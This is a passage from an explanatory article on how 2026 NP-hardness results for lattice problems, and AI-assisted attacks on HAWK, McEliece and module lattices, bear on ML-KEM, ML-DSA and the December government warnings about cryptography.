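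The targets in the proof are also very different from those in encryption. In an LWE instance, the target's distance from the lattice is much smaller than the length of the shortest vector. In OpenAI's construction, every target is at least √R from the lattice, where R is the number of ones in the intended solution. Even for the smallest formulas, that distance is roughly 10^200, while the shortest vector has length at most 2.

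### How hardness reaches the shortest vector problem

One reduction turns CVP instances into SVP instances, but it loses almost all of the gap. The obvious first step is to add the target t to the basis. If a lattice point v is close to t, then v − t is a short vector of the enlarged lattice. But the original lattice may already contain shorter vectors unrelated to the target, such as (2, 0, …, 0).

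To exclude these, the reduction attaches a second lattice with two unusual properties. All its nonzero vectors are long, but a great many of its points lie fairly close to some centre s. *Deterministic Parameterized Inapproximability of the Shortest Vector and Minimum Distance Problems* gives a version of the construction. Extra coordinates force each vector from the first lattice to match one from the second:

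- A vector that does not use t must match a nonzero vector of the second lattice, which makes it long.
- A vector v − t can match one of the many points near s, so it stays short.

Finding such a centre was the obstacle for nearly thirty years. A random centre works with high probability, which is why the early hardness proofs for SVP used randomness. Wan constructed one explicitly and proved that it works, using Pierre Deligne's theorem on the number of solutions to polynomial equations over finite fields.

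The loss comes from the distance between the lattice points and the centre of the ball, s. The reduction needs more than polynomially many lattice points in the ball, but Wan notes that only polynomially many fit if the radius is less than 1/√2 times the length of the shortest vector. The distances from s to these points are therefore not much smaller than the vector lengths they are compared with, so this method only gives a factor below √2 for SVP. Starting from Song's n^0.49 instead of a constant factor does not raise that limit.

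Wan then raised the factor to any constant by taking products of a lattice with itself. The first version of *Euclidean SVP is deterministically NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor* also claimed hardness for factors that grow with the dimension. That argument relied on a published formula for such products, which turned out to be false, and the revised version drops the claim.

Larger factors are available for other norms. Hair and Sahai (2025) gave the first deterministic proof that SVP is NP-hard in a finite norm, for every p above 2. The main results now are:

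| Who | Year | Norm | Factor for SVP | Type of reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajtai | 1998 | Euclidean | exact only | randomized |
| Khot | 2005 | every finite p > 1 | any constant | randomized |
| Hair and Sahai | 2025 | p > 2 | almost polynomial | deterministic |
| Wan | 2026 | every finite p | below 2^(1/p) | deterministic |
| Wan | August 2026 | every finite p | any constant | deterministic |
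| Hair and Sahai | August 2026 | p > 2 | a small power of n | deterministic |

The last result is the one OpenAI's proof made possible. Hair and Sahai kept the proof's tables and power sums but replaced parity with arithmetic modulo a large prime q. Instead of (2, 0, …, 0), the lattice then contains (q, 0, …, 0), which is too long to interfere with the proof.

The method works only for p above 2 because different norms treat spread-out vectors differently. A satisfying assignment gives a vector spread over R blocks of coordinates. An unwanted vector may sit in a single block, where it has more than T nonzero entries, T being the number of power sums. After a suitable transformation of the blocks, comparing the lengths of the two vectors means comparing R with T^(p/2). R is larger than T, so at p = 2 the unwanted vector could be shorter. At p = 4, T^(p/2) is T², which is much larger than R,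 so the unwanted vector is longer.

For ordinary distances, then, the proven factors for SVP are constants, while encryption needs at least about n.

Hardness proofs have also moved closer to LWE. *Hardness of Unique Shortest Vectors and Bounded Distance Decoding* proves that CVP stays NP-hard, under randomized reductions, even when the target is guaranteed to be close to the lattice. The guaranteed distance can be any fixed fraction of the shortest vector's length, such as 1%. Earlier proofs applied only to distances of more than 1/√2 of that length, where several lattice points may qualify. The result settles a question that Dadush and colleagues raised in 2014. But in the theory behind LWE, the fraction shrinks as a power of n, and the new proof does not cover fractions that small for ordinary (Euclidean) distance. It also applies only to worst-case instances.

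### From the hardest lattices to random keys

Cryptographers learned early that basing an encryption scheme on an NP-hard problem does not make it secure. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a scheme based on the knapsack problem, the problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. The problem is NP-hard, but Adi Shamir broke the scheme within a few years because its keys were much easier instances than the hardest ones. Later attacks on knapsack schemes used lattice algorithms.

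In 1996 Ajtai found a random lattice problem that is as hard as certain other lattice problems are in the worst case. The problem, now called short integer solutions (SIS), is to take a list of random vectors modulo q and find small whole-number multipliers, not all zero, that make the vectors add up to zero. With q = 17 and single numbers in place of vectors, the list 5, 9, 12 has the multipliers 1, 0, 1 as a solution, because 5 + 12 = 17, which is zero modulo 17.

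Suppose a program can solve random SIS instances. In a later form due to Micciancio and Regev, the reduction uses that program to find short vectors in any lattice:

1. Draw many random arrows, just long enough that their endpoints fall almost evenly over the lattice's repeating cell.
2. Divide each side of the cell into q parts and round each endpoint to the resulting grid. Whatever the lattice, the grid coordinates are now nearly random vectors modulo q.
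3. Give these vectors to the program. The multipliers that it returns make the coordinates add up to zero modulo q, so the same combination of rounded arrows is a lattice vector.
4. Use the short vectors found this way to make a smaller cell, and repeat. The rounding errors shrink each time.

The final vectors are short because the arrows and the multipliers are small. The vectors are not the shortest possible, since the arrows have to be long enough to cover the cell and the program adds many of them. Micciancio and Regev reduced the total loss to a factor slightly above n.

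Regev proved in 2005 that a fast algorithm for LWE would give a fast quantum algorithm that approximates GapSVP in every lattice to within a factor of about n/α, where α is the size of the errors relative to q. Errors of about q/√n give a factor of n^1.5, and errors of about q/n give n². The factor is always above n because the errors must be smaller than q for decryption to work. Peikert later proved a version that doesn't need a quantum computer but has a larger factor.

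Cryptographers care about worst-case hardness because of these reductions. Building encryption on P ≠ NP alone would require proving GapSVP NP-hard at a factor where Regev's theorem applies, and that would imply NP = coNP. Aggarwal, Bennett and colleagues (2023) showed that the factor falls to about √n for secret-key encryption and about n for public-key encryption if the reduction may take exponential time, with a small constant in the exponent. GapSVP must then resist exponential-time algorithms too, which NP-hardness does not guarantee.

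Worst-case reductions also lose dimension. Peikert gave the example of a reduction from dimension n to dimension 10n. For a scheme that uses random instances of dimension 1,000, it would guarantee only that the scheme is as hard to break as the worst lattices of dimension 100. The best practical methods solve SVP in dimension 100 in about 2^29 steps, which takes an ordinary computer seconds. The reduction would still show that the scheme's design is sound for large enough n, but it would give almost no assurance about the security of a key of this size.

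In any case, Regev's theorem doesn't cover ML-KEM. It requires errors of roughly √n, which is around 20 for the smallest version of ML-KEM, where n is 512. That version uses errors between −3 and 3, because smaller errors make the scheme more efficient.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA also rely on module lattices, which have extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, distinguishes these from unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give attackers less to exploit. A problem that is hard for general lattices may be easier for structured ones, because an algorithm might use the structure. Even for cyclic lattices, where moving the last entry of any lattice vector to the front gives another lattice vector, SVP needed a separate proof of NP-hardness, given in *Euclidean SVP is NP-hard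 for Cyclic Lattices* (2026).

### Why no key size changes

Designers choose key sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks need. The main attacks on LWE turn it into a lattice problem and then improve the basis with BKZ, an algorithm by Claus Schnorr. BKZ repeatedly solves SVP in blocks of some smaller dimension b. Larger blocks give shorter vectors but take much longer.

The usual estimate, called core-SVP, counts only the steps needed to solve SVP in a single block. For a block of dimension b, Bennett gives about 2^(0.292b) steps on an ordinary computer and 2^(0.265b) on a quantum computer. If an attack needs blocks of dimension 400, that is about 2^117 or 2^106 steps. Designers adjust the scheme's dimension, q and errors until the number of steps is high enough. This calculation does not use NP-hardness, so the theorem gives no reason to make keys smaller or larger.

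Bennett illustrates how much depends on the exact running time. An algorithm that takes 2^(b/20) steps would make today's parameters insecure, and one that takes 2^√b steps would effectively break many lattice schemes. At b = 400, both take 2^20 steps, or about a million. To get back to 2^106, designers would need blocks of dimension 2,120 in the first case and 11,236 in the second. Both running times grow faster than any polynomial, so either algorithm could exist even if P ≠ NP.

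Even progress on algorithms does not always affect key sizes. Until this summer, the fastest method for SVP with a proven running time on an ordinary computer took about 2^n steps. Several papers in August lowered this to a little over 2^(0.7n), and Hhan (2026) reached about 2^(n/2) in *Finding a Shortest Vector and More in 2^{n/2+o(n)} Time*. Peikert said that the August papers did not appear to change any security estimates. The estimates already assume a faster running time of 2^(0.292n), which nobody has proved but researchers expect from experiments and plausible assumptions.

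### How much reassurance is left?

Peikert finds some reassurance in the theorem because the factors used in encryption are much closer to those for which CVP is NP-hard than to those that fast algorithms achieve. CVP is now known to be NP-hard for factors almost up to √n, while fast algorithms achieve only enormous factors, close to 2^n. At n = 1,000, the factors used in encryption are about 32 to 32,000 times larger than √n, but Babai's factor is more than 10^144 times larger than the largest of them, n². Peikert said this gives him a "warm and fuzzy feeling" that the problems behind encryption are hard too.

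The hardness results are only half of this argument. The other half is the failure to find better algorithms, which was already the main reason to trust lattice-based encryption before August and still is. Song's strengthening of the theorem shows that no fast algorithm can solve CVP within a factor of, say, n^0.4 unless P = NP. Such an algorithm would have broken every lattice scheme, because it would also solve SVP within that factor. But an attacker could break these schemes with a weaker algorithm.

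Being close to the NP-hard range is also weaker evidence of hardness than it sounds, because a slightly larger approximation factor can make an NP-hard problem easy. On the lattices that Song's proof constructs, CVP is NP-hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1/2−ε), but the fast algorithm for codes achieves a factor of about √(n/log n). If lattice problems are hard at a factor of n, the hard instances must come from other lattices.

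ML-KEM is no harder to break than it was in July, since attackers have the same algorithms and designers use the same estimates. Press coverage describing the theorem as reinforcing post-quantum encryption is misleading if it suggests otherwise. The description is fair only in Peikert's informal sense. He had expected CVP to be easier than it turned out to be, so he can reasonably be slightly more confident about related problems.

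### Code-based encryption

The companion results for codes raise the same question about Classic McEliece, the best-known code-based scheme. Its public key describes a binary code, and the sender hides a message by adding errors to a codeword. The smallest version uses 3,488-bit codewords with 64 errors. The receiver can remove the errors because the code is secretly a Goppa code, which has a fast decoding method.

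An attacker on McEliece has to find the only codeword within a certain distance, so hardness of approximation is irrelevant. *Hardness of Unique Shortest Vectors and Bounded Distance Decoding* has a more relevant result, which confirms a 1997 conjecture by Alexander Vardy under randomized reductions. General binary codes are NP-hard to decode even when there are so few errors that only one codeword can fit, as in McEliece.

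But McEliece uses codes with a secret structure rather than general codes, and anyone who knows that structure can decode quickly. Its security therefore depends on how well the public key hides the structure, and an attack published in August 2026 targets this. Peikert said that researchers have broken virtually all the variants of McEliece that use other codes, and that he has never heard a good explanation of why the original survived. The variants were broken even though general decoding is NP-hard.

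## Has anything else published in 2026 weakened lattice-based encryption?

Nothing published in 2026 gives a practical way to break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. But several other findings appeared within months of the CVP theorem and are easy to confuse with it. One badly weakened a candidate signature scheme. Another, which needs a quantum computer, raises a theoretical question about the structured lattices in the federal standards. The government warnings in December were prompted by weaknesses in other cryptography.

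| Finding | Published by | What it touches | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK, July | Anthropic | HAWK, a candidate signature scheme | Stands |
| Faster exact SVP, August | Several groups | No scheme in use | Stands, with no effect on key sizes |
| Quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, August | Daniel Simon | Would have threatened most lattice schemes | Apparently refuted |
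| Faster algorithm for 3SAT, October | OpenAI | Structured LWE, in theory | Proved, but no gain at any real size |
| Quantum algorithm for module lattices, November | Anthropic | ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FN-DSA, in theory | Under study, far too slow to use |
| Undisclosed weaknesses, December | OpenAI and Anthropic | Not NIST's post-quantum standards | Details withheld |

### The attack on HAWK

On 28 July, four days before OpenAI released the CVP theorem, Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based digital signature scheme. HAWK had reached the third round of a NIST competition for additional signature schemes, but nobody had deployed it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, although HAWK had come through two years of expert review. The researcher who supervised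 the model was not a lattice specialist and mostly helped it organise its work.

HAWK rests on the lattice isomorphism problem, which is roughly to find the rotation that turns one lattice into another. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rest on other problems, and Anthropic said that the attack does not extend to other NIST signature candidates or to lattice-based cryptography in general. The Hacker News (2026) reported the company's estimates of the work needed to recover a key:

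| Version | Earlier estimate | Estimate after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

Only HAWK-256, the smallest version of HAWK, is within reach of the attack. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Mythos recovered keys good enough to forge signatures for two HAWK-256 test cases in a few hours on one server. Anthropic said the attack halves HAWK's key strength. This slightly overstates its own estimates, in which the exponents fall by 28% to 41%. Still, the company expects that HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its original security, and that this would remove many of the reasons for choosing it.

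Another team independently attacked HAWK with GPT-5.6, using a different mathematical method. The HAWK team then withdrew the scheme from NIST's process, according to *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026), a post on the website of the security company Entrust. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University (2026) that the team had wanted to explore a completely new direction in lattice-based cryptography, and that HAWK had got people to test the idea seriously.

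The same announcement included a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES does not use lattices, and the attack does not break the full cipher.

*AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, August 2026) reported flaws in eight published constructions, most of them lattice-based. The two researchers found the flaws with AI agents and then checked them themselves. In one construction, an electronic voting protocol, a voter under pressure could no longer hide how they had voted. All the flaws were in what the designers had built on top of the hard problems, not in the problems themselves, so a hardness theorem does not protect against such mistakes.

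The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quoted the day after the HAWK announcement, thought this was about the best time for AI to become good at finding such flaws, unless it undermines all the hard problems at once. The world is still moving to new public-key schemes, so testing them now can build confidence in those that survive.

### Faster algorithms with no effect on key sizes

The three August papers that cut the proven running time for exact SVP to a little over 2^(0.7n) steps appeared within about three days of one another. They combine established techniques more efficiently. On Security Cryptography Whatever, Peikert said the previous record dated from 2015. Some authors credited AI with the idea and others did not mention it, but Peikert thought AI had clearly made the difference.

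In dimension 400, the proven running time falls from about 2^400 steps to a little over 2^280, and Hhan's algorithm lowers it further, to about 2^200. Both are still far above the 2^117 steps that designers already assume, which is why Peikert saw no effect on security estimates. He added that the new algorithms find the exact shortest vector, while an attacker needs only an approximate one.

OpenAI's result of 26 October has a similarly remote connection to encryption. The company refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. A faster algorithm for 3SAT can also speed up other problems, if they translate into formulas that are not much larger. Several people have since used the refutation to derive attacks on structured lattices that take slightly less than exponential time on ordinary computers.

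One example is *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. It deals mainly with a version of LWE whose secret consists of zeros and ones, and extends its result to other versions under further assumptions. Smart offers it for mathematicians to review and does not claim a practical attack.

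OpenAI's algorithm does not provide a practical attack on lattice-based encryption, because it saves time only on formulas too large for any computer ever to store. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm just tries every combination on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits.

### Simon's quantum claim

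Also in August, Daniel Simon posted a draft in which he claimed to have found a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. Such an algorithm would have been much more serious than the attack on HAWK, because it would have led to fast quantum algorithms for the lattice problems behind nearly all lattice-based encryption.

Peikert explained the problem by comparing it with Shor's algorithm, the quantum method that would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Shor's algorithm finds a hidden shift in a cyclic group, which we can picture as the rotations of a regular polygon with very many corners. The dihedral group also contains the polygon's reflections. Adding them seems to remove the quantum computer's advantage, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for the dihedral problem in the three decades since Shor's discovery.

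No existing quantum computer could run the proposed algorithm, even on a small example, so cryptographers had to judge it by reading the proof. By 13 August, when the hosts recorded the episode with Peikert, readers had found substantial errors in more than one place that did not look easy to fix. Peikert warned that a flawed proof does not show that the approach is hopeless, and he expected a clearer answer soon. When the episode came out on 26 August, the hosts added that the claim looked "busted" and linked to a second paper. They said the alarm had lasted about a week.

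Peikert does not attach much weight to the exact approximation factor a new quantum algorithm reaches. If an approach worked for a factor of n³, he would expect others to reduce the factor to n² and below, and he would want cryptographers to abandon the affected problems without waiting for those improvements.

### Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices

Anthropic's November lattice papers are the most important of these findings for the federal standards. On 16 November the company shared them with several outside cryptographers, who published an assessment two weeks later as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The papers' main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices, including some versions of module LWE. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use module lattices.

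For a fixed number of blocks, the algorithm runs in quasipolynomial time, roughly n^(log n), where n is the size of a single block, not the dimension of the whole lattice. The security of such schemes against quantum computers therefore grows much more slowly with block size than cryptographers had believed.

Stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, however, add more blocks of the same size, 256, rather than using larger blocks. FN-DSA, another NIST signature scheme, also belongs to the affected family, according to Ryan (2026) in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, an explanation for the security firm Trail of Bits. The standardized schemes use fixed block sizes of 256, 512 or 1,024, and the attack needs far larger ones to be worthwhile.

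The formula leaves out constants in the exponent, and the exponent also grows with the number of blocks, so the formula can easily mislead at these sizes. For n = 256, n^(log₂ n) is only 256^8, or 2^64. Under assumptions that favour the attacker, CIRG estimated that breaking the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, would actually take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer operations, and even those attacks are out of reach.

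Anthropic's algorithm exploits one of the number systems that cryptographers prefer. The hardness theorems for CVP don't cover those systems, so the result doesn't contradict the theorems.

CIRG expects others to improve the algorithm soon. Nobody knows yet whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed at the sizes in use. Ryan says the result does not yet break the three schemes, but thinks cryptographers should reassess their key strengths.

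Anthropic's other findings are more reassuring. The company found no better attack using an ordinary computer on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its results also strengthen the theory behind unstructured schemes. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for their security.

Both assessments advise against abandoning the new standards. CIRG recommends that organizations continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level each application can support, and design systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. Ryan advises organizations that already use the three schemes to do nothing for now, because changing keys in a hurry is more likely to expose data than the new algorithm is. NIST had made no statement on the results by 1 December, and Ryan expected that settling what they mean for the standards would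 take weeks or months.

CIRG also wants NIST to standardize more schemes that rest on different mathematics. One obvious alternative is Classic McEliece, but it was the target of the August attack. According to Peikert, that attack also runs in quasipolynomial time, and the paper describing it estimates that telling a real public key from random data takes somewhat more than 2^100 steps for actual key sizes. Decrypting messages takes a comparable number of steps, if some unproved assumptions hold.

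### Why the December warnings are not about lattices

Cryptographers had been growing more concerned about AI since October, when OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 722 papers in the collection, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The release worried some of the world's leading cryptographers, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. They reportedly feared what further advances might reveal, not a scheme OpenAI had already broken.

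On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) advised everyone who owns, operates or supplies national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes text in which the agency gave a new reason besides quantum computers, which was that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use.

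The government wants organizations to move towards lattices, though a reader could easily conclude that lattices were the problem because the advice came two days after CIRG's assessment. In OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards, which include the lattice-based ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

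Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI removed most of the remaining doubt in a joint statement on 5 December. They said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

The companies did not name the schemes. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume the problem concerns anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. This fits the joint statement, because the new standards rely on different mathematics.

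According to a separate joint statement quoted in EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), recent advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. British officials also saw no immediate threat. Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless moved up their deadlines for switching their systems to post-quantum cryptography. They had expected to finish several years from now, and they now aim for the first half of 2027.

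The advice is modest evidence in favour of lattices, because officials who know the undisclosed findings still want the country's most sensitive systems to use the new standards. The evidence is only modest, since the main alternative is the older methods, which a large quantum computer would break.

The warnings also make ML-KEM more important. An attacker has to break both parts of X25519MLKEM768, the web's combined key exchange, to defeat it. If the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, ML-KEM may have to provide most or all of the protection.

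### What remains undisclosed

OpenAI and Anthropic have not revealed which schemes the weaknesses affect, how much computation an attack would take, or whether they both found the same flaw. They have also withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and restricted access to the findings.

As a result, outsiders cannot check the assurance that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. The assurance is credible because both companies are moving their own systems to those standards and would suffer if it were wrong. But it covers only the weaknesses they reported to the government, not how hard either company has tried to break ML-KEM and ML-DSA with its strongest models.

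A failed search for attacks is good evidence of security only if it was thorough. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much work they spent on each. Anthropic's November findings include some of this information for lattices, but the joint statement includes none of it.

OpenAI may also be looking for attacks less than it could. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told staff to stop using its AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems that might break cryptography. In the joint statement, however, the companies defend such research as a way to give defenders time, and cite Goldwasser's view that slowing it will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two positions are compatible if Chen's instruction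 allows controlled tests. If it does not, there will be less evidence about whether lattice-based encryption can withstand OpenAI's models.
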